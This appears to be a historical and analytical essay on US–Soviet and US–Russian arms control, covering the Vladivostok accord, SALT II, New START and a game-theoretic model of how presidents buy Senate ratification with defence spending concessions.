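Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted arms deals with Moscow, thought this was a bad trade because the Soviet Union could develop MIRVs too. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes his argument that "technology cannot substitute for numbers". He wrote an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. Nixon's administration accepted it after Jackson dropped a harsher proposal that threatened to cancel the Interim Agreement if the Soviet Union kept building up. The Senate adopted the amendment 56 to 35, and it became part of the joint resolution by which the U.S. Congress (1972) approved the agreement that September.

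Legally, the amendment was only a request. But 56 senators had just voted for equal numbers, far more than it takes to block a treaty, and both Moscow and the White House knew it. The amendment tied the president's hands much as Schelling described, though less tightly, since senators can change their minds.

### The Moscow summit, June–July 1974

Nixon went to Moscow in June 1974 hoping to limit Soviet MIRVs before there were many of them, but his government had two incompatible plans. Henry Kissinger, both secretary of state and national security adviser, wanted to extend the Interim Agreement, with the Soviets keeping their lead in launchers and the Americans getting a lead in MIRVed missiles. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Senator Henry Jackson wanted equal numbers of launchers and limits on throw weight, the load a country's missiles can lift. Soviet missiles could lift more,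 and according to the Defense Department's official history, they would be a real threat to America's land-based Minuteman missiles once they were accurate and fitted with MIRVs.

State Department historians reconstructed the bargaining in the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985). In March 1974 Kissinger asked for a 5-to-3 American lead in MIRVed missiles. Brezhnev first offered equal numbers. After a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, he offered 1,100 for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. In June the Americans proposed 1,150 and 750, with no MIRVs on the largest missiles.

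By then the Pentagon was close to open revolt. Schlesinger wrote to Jackson on 3 June supporting the senator's position over the president's. Just before the summit, he proposed terms even more favourable to the United States than those Moscow had already rejected. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the navy's member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later wrote that he had wanted the talks deadlocked or postponed until the government could "talk rationally". Some officials feared that Nixon would sign something rash to escape impeachment over the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. They also distrusted him and Kissinger for keeping so much of the earlier negotiations to themselves.

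Nixon and Brezhnev discussed MIRVs on 30 June at Oreanda, on the Black Sea. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Kissinger said that even the American proposal would mean "a bitter struggle" for approval at home. Brezhnev replied that he was not to blame for Jackson's interpretations, and that if American newspapers printed their views, Moscow could print its own in *Pravda*. The next day Kissinger warned him that the American figures would "produce an explosion" in the United States. The Politburo met that afternoon, and in the evening Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told Kissinger that Moscow would accept only an agreement based on equality.

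The argument may have failed because it left Brezhnev little reason to offer a compromise. If 1,150 to 750 could barely pass in Washington, terms closer to his own figures would do even worse. Kissinger himself thought that Nixon had no domestic support for any significant agreement. Kissinger had also undercut the argument in March, when Brezhnev mentioned the attacks on Nixon and Kissinger insisted that he was rejecting the Soviet offer on its merits, not because of trouble at home.

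Brezhnev made the same kind of argument. In *The Detente Dilemma*, a magazine extract from his memoirs, Kissinger (1982) recalls Brezhnev saying that if he accepted a wider American lead, "I will be destroyed". Kissinger also told the British foreign secretary that two Soviet generals had "jumped up all the time" to point things out to Brezhnev during a presentation on American warheads. Kissinger took this as a sign of military pressure.

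Kissinger's memoirs conflict with the documents about what he proposed at Oreanda. He wrote that it was a variant of the Pentagon's plan, which would make Schlesinger largely responsible for the failure. The State Department historians doubted this in 1985, although they had no record of the conversation. The record published since then supports them. Brezhnev rejected Kissinger's own plan, an offer of 1,150 and 750 that Kissinger called the proposal he had already given the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

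The leaders did sign some smaller agreements, including a ban on underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. But American liberals wanted a complete ban, conservatives did not want to save this one, and the Senate did not approve it until 1990.

### What Moscow made of Watergate

Participants and historians disagree about how Brezhnev judged Nixon's prospects. Kissinger wrote that the Soviets thought Nixon would probably fall, and would lack authority even if he survived. The State Department historians concluded that Soviet leaders had expected him to survive, but recognized by the time of the summit that he might be impeached. Dobrynin's memoir, *In Confidence*, is closer to the historians' view. He recalled that Soviet leaders struggled to understand how such a scandal could bring down a president, and suspected a campaign against détente, the policy of easing tensions between the two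 countries.

The Soviets knew that Nixon was in trouble, and they offered to help. In May Dobrynin delivered a message from Brezhnev hinting that a successful summit might win Nixon support at home. In Moscow the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, told Nixon that a test ban would give him "a very strong position in public opinion". But they would not give way on missiles. Unlike the Americans with Torrijos, they apparently did not think saving Nixon was worth a large concession.

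Kissinger thought that Brezhnev wanted a counterpart who could carry out an agreement, and that Nixon was losing the power to do so. Yet he admitted that he could not tell whether Watergate had caused the deadlock or had given Moscow an excuse for a decision made for other reasons. The terms alone may explain the deadlock. By Brezhnev's count, the American plan would have allowed the United States 8,500 warheads on its MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union 4,500. Kissinger replied that this count left out more than 1,600 Soviet missiles with single warheads, but even his total of about 6,100 Soviet warheads left the Soviets well behind.

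Kissinger and Gromyko did agree on one useful idea at the summit, which was to aim for a ten-year agreement running to 1985. This would give the Soviets time to catch up in MIRVs under equal limits.

### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974. His successor, Gerald Ford, had never won a national election, and in September he lost much of his popularity by pardoning Nixon. He agreed to meet Brezhnev near Vladivostok in November. The Ford Library says his agreement depended on progress in preliminary talks, but State Department historians found that he had accepted without any assurance of results.

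In Moscow that October, Brezhnev made an offer sooner than Kissinger expected. According to a report filed with the Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger speculated that Brezhnev wanted to wait for the American congressional elections. Over the next two days, Brezhnev offered limits of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,000 for the United States, then raised the American figure to 2,200. He also accepted a limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles.

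The second part of the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* shows how much Jackson's demand now mattered. Kissinger advised Ford to insist on equal totals "for political reasons", even though the United States would have to keep obsolete weapons to reach even 2,200 launchers. The Americans were going to press for another 200 launchers that they had no military use for.

According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 23 November, Ford told Brezhnev that anything but equivalence would be "politically impossible" in the United States. To get around this, Brezhnev suggested an official limit of 2,400 for each side and a letter from Ford promising to build only 2,200. Ford and Kissinger refused, saying Americans would not accept less than equal numbers. Kissinger added that a letter would not bind the next president.

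Brezhnev left the room to consult his colleagues in Moscow. When he came back, he offered 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side, with no letter. He understood what Ford needed to say at home, and remarked that Ford could now tell the American people he had won full equality.

| Proposal | Launchers | US MIRVed missiles | Soviet MIRVed missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev, March 1974 | Soviet lead continues | 1,100 | 1,000 |
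| Nixon, June 1974 | Soviet lead continues | 1,150 | 750 |
| Brezhnev, October 1974 | US 2,200; USSR 2,400 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Vladivostok, November 1974 | 2,400 each, including bombers | 1,320 | 1,320 |

The Soviet Union gave up its lead in launchers and its claim to compensation for American "forward-based systems", such as nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe. The Soviet delegate Yuriy Lebedev recalled in an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Moscow had already postponed that claim once, from the first SALT talks to the second. The United States gave up the lead in MIRVed missiles that Kissinger had sought all year. Ford also promised a letter saying that American nuclear submarines would stop using their base at Rota, in Spain, after 1983.

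Dobrynin and another Soviet diplomat at the talks, Georgi Kornienko, later recalled that Brezhnev, while out of the room, had a heated telephone argument with the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, who objected to dropping the claim for compensation. Brezhnev overruled him. In 1977 Kornienko told an American negotiator that Brezhnev had spilled political blood for the accord. Both diplomats supported the deal, and the American notes cannot confirm the argument because no American heard it, but they show that Brezhnev made his biggest concession straight after consulting Moscow.

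On the morning of 24 November, Ford offered to ban long-range missiles on bombers if the Soviets put MIRVs on no more than 200 of their heaviest missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that the Soviets disagreed among themselves. Dobrynin favoured the deal and said Moscow would not want more than 200 anyway, while Gromyko said it was out of the question. Brezhnev agreed that Moscow might never deploy more than 200 but wanted to keep the right to do so, and both limits were dropped from the deal. Kissinger said he would bet any amount that the Soviets would stay below 200, but they eventually deployed about 300.

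Ford's constraints at home probably won him better terms on launchers, as the Schelling conjecture predicts. Brezhnev wanted unequal limits and tried to keep them in a side letter, but he gave way when the Americans said that Congress and the public would not accept less than equality. However, the Americans did not plan to build the launchers he conceded, and they dropped their demand for a lead in MIRVs at the same time. Jackson's amendment helped them get the equality it asked for, but that equality did not necessarily make the country safer.

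The comparison with Nixon suggests that strict ratifiers are more useful to a leader who will still be in office to deal with them. Nixon in June and Ford in November faced the same Congress and the same Jackson amendment, but Kissinger thought Brezhnev was investing in a president who might stay in office for six years. However, the Americans were also now offering equality in MIRVs, which Gromyko had demanded in July, and Ford had postponed decisions on his defence budget until after the meeting, clearly hinting that spending would rise if the meeting failed.

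### Why no treaty followed

Ford and Kissinger came home saying they had capped the arms race. The joint statement, *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), left out the figures so that Ford could brief congressional leaders first. Under it, negotiators would work out the details in Geneva from January 1975, and Ford and Brezhnev planned to sign a treaty that summer.

Jackson had got the equality he asked for in 1972, but he now complained that the ceilings were too high and should have been 1,700. This looks like the holding out that Humphreys modelled, though Jackson may also have believed what he said, and liberal senators who supported the accord wanted lower ceilings too. In December Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, a separate measure that made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Brezhnev refused to trade on that basis, which left him without one of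 the main economic benefits he had expected from détente, but he and Ford both still wanted a treaty.

The first obstacle came from the wording of the deal. On 24 November Ford had offered to count ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, though he had sometimes left out the word "ballistic". When Brezhnev summed up, he said only "missiles" with a range over 600 kilometres, and added that a plane carrying 20 of them would count as 20 launchers. Kissinger agreed to write down the terms exactly as Brezhnev had stated them.

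The missing word, "ballistic", mattered because the Americans were developing long-range cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets rather than ballistic missiles. Under Brezhnev's rule, 120 bombers carrying 20 cruise missiles each would count as 2,400 launchers, the whole American allowance. If only ballistic missiles counted, the same bombers would count as 120. Kissinger had encouraged the cruise missile programme in 1973 partly as something to trade away, but by 1975 the Pentagon wanted to keep it.

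The other dispute was over the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. The Soviets said it was a medium-range aircraft and not subject to SALT. The Pentagon said it could reach the United States, at least with refuelling or on a one-way flight, and so should count toward the ceiling of 2,400. In January 1975, before the Geneva talks resumed, the National Security Council told the American delegation to take a tough line on including it.

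In May 1975, Moscow proposed to count every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as MIRVed, a useful concession that would have made the limit of 1,320 much easier to check. But the same proposal restricted cruise missiles, and Moscow still refused to count the Backfire. Ford and Brezhnev met in Helsinki that summer and made no real progress. Ford's position at home was getting worse. Conservatives were furious that he had declined to receive the exiled Soviet writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, and even the *New York Times*, which usually supported détente, opposed his trip to Helsinki.

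In November 1975 Ford dismissed Schlesinger as defense secretary and replaced him with Donald Rumsfeld, his White House chief of staff. He also removed Kissinger as national security adviser, though Kissinger remained secretary of state. These changes did not make the Pentagon easier to manage. Later that month Ronald Reagan, the former governor of California, announced he would run against Ford for the Republican nomination, and he made détente one of his main targets.

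Kissinger went to Moscow in January 1976 to try to settle both disputes. He and Brezhnev came close to agreeing that a bomber carrying long-range cruise missiles would count as one vehicle under the limit of 1,320, however many missiles it carried. Kissinger also sought limits on the Backfire outside the main ceiling, and Brezhnev offered assurances about the plane's range. While Kissinger was still in Moscow, the Joint Chiefs told Ford that they did not support the compromise, and Rumsfeld opposed it too.

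Ford had the authority to overrule Rumsfeld and the Joint Chiefs, but he still needed the Senate. He wrote in his memoir, *A Time to Heal*, that the Senate would never have approved a treaty if Rumsfeld or the Chiefs testified against it. This gave them something close to a veto, although they had no formal vote. In February Ford proposed signing what the two sides had agreed and leaving the Backfire and most of the cruise missile questions for later. Brezhnev refused in March because this would have let the Americans keep developing the weapons he most wanted to limit.

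Reagan won the North Carolina primary that month, and Ford had already stopped using the word "détente". Ford narrowly beat Reagan for the nomination in August and lost the election to Jimmy Carter in November. Reagan's challenge contributed to the failure mainly by making it politically riskier for Ford to overrule the Pentagon. The argument over cruise missiles and the Backfire was already ten months old when Reagan entered the race.

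Carter's SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the basic structure of the Vladivostok accord. Kissinger pointed out that it allowed 1,200 MIRVed missiles, when Brezhnev had offered a limit of 1,000 in March 1974, and that the Soviets had by then passed the lower figure, which Washington had considered intolerable. He was defending his own record, and nobody knows whether the Senate would have approved the earlier offer. But five years of holding out had left the Soviet Union with a higher limit on the weapons that worried the Pentagon most.

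## SALT II and New START in the US Senate

Carter signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Republican presidents have had an easier time. The Senate approved Nixon's first SALT agreements by 88 votes to 2, and in 2003 it approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty unanimously. A popular explanation, summed up in the phrase "only Nixon could go to China," is that a leader known as a hawk can make peace with an enemy because nobody suspects him of being soft.

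In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that a dove can also get an arms treaty approved if he makes the extra concessions at home that they call the ratification premium. If Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, they write, he could also have gone to China, "but his ticket would have been more expensive".

### Why senators doubt a dove

The model has a president, a pivotal senator (the 67th most willing to approve a treaty) and an endorser, who is a senator specializing in defence. The endorser knows as much as the president about whether the rival country will keep its promises, but the pivotal senator lacks this information.

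All three weigh military spending against everything else the country could buy. Each one's payoff is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

where *m* is the share of national resources that their own country spends on its military and *f* is the share that the rival spends. The first part is what remains for other uses. The second is the benefit of being strong compared with the rival, and *g* is how much a person values that benefit. Hawks have a high *g*.

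Suppose the United States spends 6 percent of its resources on its military and the rival spends 4 percent. A treaty would bring both down to 2 percent, but the rival might cheat and stay at 4. With some invented values of *g*, the formula gives these gains and losses compared with having no treaty, in percentage points of national resources:

| | *g* | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
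| Dovish president | 0.10 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Pivotal senator | 0.25 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| Hawkish president | 0.36 | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Endorser | 0.49 | −0.9 | −9.1 |

The dovish president gains even if the rival cheats, because he thought 6 percent was too much in the first place. His signature therefore tells the pivotal senator nothing about the rival. She should vote for his treaty only if she already thinks the chance of compliance is above 64 percent. The hawkish president would lose badly if the rival cheated, so he signs only when he knows it won't, and she can safely follow him. (A president as hawkish as the endorser would not sign this treaty at all.)

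If senators always approved the dove's treaty, he would propose it even when he knew that the rival would cheat. To discourage this, they have to reject the treaty some of the time, including sometimes when it is good. The dove can avoid the risk of rejection by proposing smaller cuts that the endorser will support without getting anything in return, if the rival will still sign.

### What an endorsement costs

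The dovish president can also win the endorser's support with a side payment. If the rival is going to comply, the endorser loses only 0.9 points from the treaty, so a payment slightly larger than that is enough. The treaty is worth 3 points to the president, who still gains after making the payment. If the rival is going to cheat, the endorser wants more than 9.1 points, but the treaty is worth only 1.3 to the president, so the president won't offer enough to persuade him.

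This is why an endorsement is still informative when everyone knows that the president made concessions to get it. The pivotal senator has to see those concessions as well as the endorsement. If a well-informed hawk gave his support in return for little, he must expect the rival to comply with the treaty.

The president could offer concessions directly to the pivotal senator, but she would have to worry that he wanted her vote for a bad treaty. Only an offer above 1.3 points would reassure her, since a president who expected cheating would not offer that much. The endorser already knows whether to expect cheating, so the president can win the endorser's support with a smaller offer.

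A more dovish president wants deeper cuts, and the endorser demands more for supporting them. In this example, the endorser would demand 3.9 points for a cut to 1.5 percent. At some level the president does better to refuse to pay and risk a defeat, or to bypass the Senate with an executive agreement.

Polarization also increases what the president must offer for an endorsement. Suppose the endorser and the pivotal senator belong to the other party, and each values denying the president a victory at 1 point. The offer needed to win the endorser's support rises to 1.9 points, and the pivotal senator's gain from a treaty that works falls to 0.5. If she values denying the president a victory at 2 points, she votes no even when she is sure the rival will comply. An observer could not tell her from a sincere hawk, and Kreps and colleagues admit that their model cannot separate the two motives.

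Researchers expect leaders to win senators' support mostly by offering military spending that the treaty does not limit. A senator who had traded his support for a new highway would have trouble persuading colleagues that the treaty was safe. As a result, a treaty negotiated by a dovish leader would reduce a country's total military effort by less than its terms suggest.

The model greatly simplifies the foreign government, which offers a fixed concession and accepts any treaty with big enough American cuts. It cannot respond to a hawkish Senate by offering better terms, so the model leaves out the Schelling conjecture. It also cannot back out when the president promises new weapons to win votes. Kreps and colleagues reply that an endorser can always ask for more after the signing, whatever the president won abroad, and that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter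 and Obama offered.

### Nixon's low price

Nixon gave up little in his 1972 campaign for approval. The Joint Chiefs wanted newer weapons, so the administration backed the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, steps that Kissinger said it was "determined to do anyway". Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, expected trouble from right-wing Republicans but thought they had nowhere else to go.

Jackson could have been a serious opponent, but he settled for his amendment about the next treaty. That left Ford and Carter to deliver most of what he had been promised. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement by 88–2 each, and the House of Representatives also approved the Interim Agreement, by 329–7.

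### Carter looks for an endorser

Carter looked like a dove from his first day in office, when he spoke in his inaugural address of eliminating all nuclear weapons. He soon asked the Pentagon to study deep cuts, and he cancelled the B-1 bomber, a decision that his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called "politically costly". American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) describes how he hoped for rapid progress but had to settle for gradual progress.

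In November 1978 Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, counted 24 undecided senators. Carter needed 20 of them. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records him telling a group of editors in May 1979 that the SALT II vote was perhaps the most important the senators would ever cast, and that rejection would be devastating. By saying this in public, Carter also showed potential endorsers that they could demand a lot in return for their support.

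Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It kept the Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers until the start of 1981, when the limit was to fall to 2,250. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, the Soviet Union would have had to give up about 270 launchers and bombers, while the United States was below the limit and could have added some.

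Many hawks disliked SALT II. The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* quotes a group of retired officers who had called it an "act of phased surrender" two months before it was finished. Some critics had specific complaints, such as the lack of a limit on the number of Backfire bombers, but most saw the treaty as one more sign of American retreat, so better terms might not have won them over.

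Carter approached three possible endorsers. To please Jackson, the administration had put his protégé, General Edward Rowny, on the negotiating team as the Joint Chiefs' representative. Rowny resigned just before the Vienna summit, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had helped Carter with the Panama Canal treaties but now wanted to run for president. White House aides thought in May that he might support the treaty if he could make the administration "pay a huge and well-publicized price". Baker announced his opposition on 27 June.

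That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military affairs. Senator Lawton Chiles explained to a reporter why most senators looked for somebody else to follow: "SALT is incredibly complicated. It hurts your head." Nunn had some doubts about the treaty, but he cared more about the whole defence budget, which he thought Carter had neglected. In late July he said he would support SALT II in return for a substantial increase in the budget. On 2 August he and two colleagues asked for growth of at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation, compared with the 3 percent Carter had requested.

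Carter resisted because this was more than even the Pentagon had requested, and inflation was already high. He also risked losing votes on the left. Three liberal senators had warned him in March not to buy more of the weapons that the treaty did not limit. He conceded part of the increase in early October, and on 12 December he announced growth of about 4 percent. Nunn was still not satisfied, and five days later he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about the "ongoing slippage" in America's military position compared with the Soviet Union's.

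### Cuba and Afghanistan

While Carter and Nunn negotiated, the treaty became harder to get through the Senate. At the end of August the public learned that a Soviet brigade was stationed in Cuba. It had been there since about the time of the 1962 missile crisis, and The National Interest judges that the news would have caused much less uproar a year or two earlier. Officials had to explain why they had not noticed the brigade sooner, so senators wondered whether those officials would notice cheating on missiles. The Senate postponed its hearings. Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted the treaty to wait until Carter certified that the troops had no combat role.

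Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, was undecided on SALT II when he met Brezhnev on 4 July to explain how the Senate worked. The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* recounts that the conversation grew tense over verification. By the autumn he supported the treaty. A press report from the time, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*, also describes how the committee reviewing the treaty voted down a demand that Moscow promise not to interfere with American monitoring of its missile tests. Adding that promise would have meant renegotiating with the Soviets.

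The committee approved the treaty 9–6 in November. In December the Armed Services Committee issued a damning report written by Jackson. Nunn voted against releasing it, and people thought he was leaning towards ratification.

In late December, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the Senate's debate, and it never resumed. In the model, the invasion persuaded senators that they were probably in the right-hand column of the table, where the endorser requires 9.1 points instead of 0.9. Carter could no longer win enough support with a defence budget.

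### Could SALT II have passed?

Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the ratification debate, concluded that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in "middle to late August". Some evidence supports this. In early August a conservative senator who opposed the treaty told the *Washington Post*, "I smell ratification."

Rowny disagreed, saying in his oral history, *Edward L. Rowny*, that the treaty had only about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water" for months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But he had resigned to oppose the treaty, and his count seems to describe the autumn, after the news of a Soviet brigade in Cuba. Both accounts could therefore be right, Caldwell's about August and Rowny's about December.

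Timing is a bigger problem for Caldwell's claim. In mid-August Nunn had only just set his condition for supporting the treaty, Carter was refusing to meet it, and the Foreign Relations Committee would not vote for another three months. A vote that month would have required both men to settle almost at once. It is more plausible that the treaty was within reach that summer and that Carter lost his chance by spending four months arguing over one or two percentage points of growth.

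SALT II is also an awkward case for the model. Nunn never endorsed the treaty, so nobody saw whether his endorsement would have moved the other senators. In the model, the president delivers the side payment only if the treaty passes, but Carter announced the higher budget before he had the votes. Nunn's overall voting record put him slightly to the left of the pivotal senator, although he was probably more conservative on defence than on other subjects.

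The United States and the Soviet Union largely behaved as if the Senate had approved SALT II. The Federation of American Scientists explains that a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II (SALT II) Signed* says that both sides adhered to the terms until President Ronald Reagan declared the treaty dead in May 1986. If the Senate had approved it, the treaty would have expired a few months earlier, at the end of 1985.

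### The Moscow Treaty and New START

Bush and Obama make a closer comparison than Nixon and Carter, because they signed fairly similar treaties with Russia eight years apart.

Bush's Moscow Treaty took five months to negotiate in 2002. It limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by 2012. It did not require either side to destroy weapons, and it relied on inspections under an older treaty. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". His side lost a vote on stronger verification by 50–45 but still supported the treaty, since doves preferred modest cuts to none. The Senate approved it by 95–0 in March 2003, and Bush gave senators almost nothing in return.

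New START, which Obama signed in April 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. It counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it carried, so by some measures its cuts were smaller than Bush's. It also set up a new inspection system, which addressed Kerry's earlier complaint but gave senators more to object to.

Obama's officials expected the Senate to approve New START easily. But Obama had said he wanted a world without nuclear weapons, and Senator Jeff Sessions argued that someone with that goal would not negotiate well. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in Obama's White House, later said that Bush could have told senators to trust him, but they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal he could. McFaul's account closely matches the credibility problem in the model, though he was defending a treaty he had worked on.

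New START needed at least nine Republican votes, and Republicans mostly left the bargaining to Jon Kyl, an Arizona senator who had long opposed arms treaties. Officials contacted him at least 30 times in 15 months. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernize the nuclear arsenal, which he knew Kyl wanted. In November, after Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections, Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the ten-year total to about $85 billion. Kyl still came out against the treaty that month.

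Obama kept offering the money and won the endorsement of another hawk, Bob Corker of Tennessee. Secretaries of state from the previous five Republican administrations also endorsed the treaty in a newspaper article. Obama assured the Senate in a letter that the treaty would not limit missile defence. In December the Senate approved New START by 71–26, with support from about a third of the Republicans who voted.

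It is hard to say how much of the $85 billion was a ratification premium, because Obama agreed that the arsenal needed modernizing, though he said the funds went beyond what he would have preferred. Relations with Russia were also worse than in 2002, especially after its 2008 invasion of Georgia, so senators had better reasons for doubt than Obama's reputation. The Senate had also become more partisan; in 1963, 76 percent of the Republicans who voted had supported Kennedy's test ban. Kreps and colleagues make a good case that Obama paid more than Bush, but two treaties cannot show how much of the difference was due to Obama being a dove.

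Most voters did not notice the promise of new weapons spending. In a Pew survey that December, 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Kreps and colleagues suggest that this inattention is why Democrats keep their reputation as doves. People who follow the news at all are more likely to hear that a president signed an arms treaty than that he promised to spend more on weapons to get it approved.

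### The test ban defeat of 1999

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in 1996. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 48–51, 18 votes short of two-thirds of those voting. Every Democrat who voted supported it, along with 7 percent of Republicans. Bower (2008) notes that people considered the vote the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

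Clinton found no Republican endorser who could win over the others. The vote fits three possible explanations: the Republican specialists may have thought the treaty unsafe whatever he offered, they may have wanted more concessions than he would make, or the party may have gained more from defeating him than from anything he could offer.

The treaty's scope may also have made a bargain harder to reach. Kennedy could promise the Joint Chiefs more underground tests because his treaty allowed them, but a president defending a ban on all tests could not make the same offer. If side payments usually come from whatever a treaty leaves unregulated, a more complete ban leaves a president with less to offer.

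### Do hawks make peace more easily?

A hawk's advantage depends on senators or voters knowing less than the leader does. Advice is most persuasive when it goes against the adviser's known bias, so people who cannot themselves judge a peace offer learn more from a hawk's support for it than from a dove's. In 2005 Kenneth Schultz pointed out that hawks also have an electoral advantage, because negotiating moves them towards the political centre, where there are more votes to win, but makes doves look more extreme.

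Surveys have mostly supported the idea. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, ran a series of experiments because the historical evidence was mixed, and found that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation. Experiments help because real leaders choose when to act. Doves may approach an enemy only when they are well ahead in the polls, which would make them look more successful in the historical record than they would be at other times.

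Doves can have the advantage over hawks with a foreign public. In a 2021 experiment, Americans read about a fictional Russian president who closes one of his country's seven military bases in the Arctic, where the United States has nine. About 46 percent wanted the United States to close bases in return if he had a reputation as a dove, compared with about 30 percent if he was known as a hawk. In another version, Russia had nine bases and the United States seven, so Russia would still have more after closing one. Fewer than 20 percent then wanted to reciprocate, whether he was a hawk or a dove. People apparently trust a foreign dove more, but not enough to accept being weaker.

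Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that whether hawks or doves are better at making peace depends on the political system. In a democracy the leader has to persuade voters, so hawks do better. In an autocracy voters hardly matter, and the officials who can punish the leader usually know foreign affairs as well as he does. Being a hawk does not make him more convincing to them, so doves do better because they want peace more. The best pairing should therefore be a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove. Mao Zedong seems to have recognized the advantage of democratic hawks when he told Nixon that he "preferred rightists", because they could do what the left only talked about.

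Goldfien tests the argument on Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and on Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Each case paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, and each ended in peace. The cases differ in many other ways, so it is less likely that some other shared factor explains both. They show how such a pair can succeed, but they don't show that other pairs do worse. Informed officials can also demand concessions of their own, as Marshal Grechko's quarrel with Brezhnev over Vladivostok suggests. Goldfien claims only that a hawk would find them no easier to persuade than a dove would.

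### New START expires

New START had a ten-year term, and in 2021 the two governments used its single five-year extension. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally for a year after it ended. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but that his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wrote that day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

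The Senate did not cause this failure, because Putin was proposing an informal promise that Trump could have accepted without a vote. Two House Republicans who oversee foreign policy had written in January that they were ready to help modernize arms control. A Republican president would probably have had to concede less than Obama did to get a new treaty approved, but he first had to negotiate one.

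The administration wanted a treaty broader than New START. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said it should cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out, and address the growth of China's arsenal. China refused to join, saying the two larger nuclear powers should make cuts first. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but his officials proposed talks among several countries.

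Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The Kremlin also confirmed a report that negotiators had discussed a six-month informal arrangement in Abu Dhabi, but no arrangement followed. By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

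On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates. But Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese would stop building only if he gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do for me". The United States was still not negotiating limits with either country at the start of December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). New START has ended, but the modernization that Obama promised in order to win the Senate's approval of it continues.

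## Reagan and Gorbachev at Reykjavik, 1986

Ronald Reagan's reputation as a hawk should have made it easier for him than for most presidents to get an arms treaty approved. In Reykjavik on 12 October 1986, he offered the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a deal to eliminate all of both countries' ballistic missiles within ten years. They failed to agree. Within six weeks, after criticism from American officers, members of Congress and allied governments, Reagan's officials had stopped defending the offer.

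### What each side expected

Gorbachev had asked for the meeting in a letter of 15 September. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, show how differently the two governments prepared. Gorbachev told his planners that he wanted a breakthrough and that the final aim was to abolish nuclear weapons, and he went over the details with the Politburo three days before the talks. The Americans expected only to prepare for a later summit. The most they hoped for, according to Secretary of State George Shultz's briefing book, was a limit on missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400.

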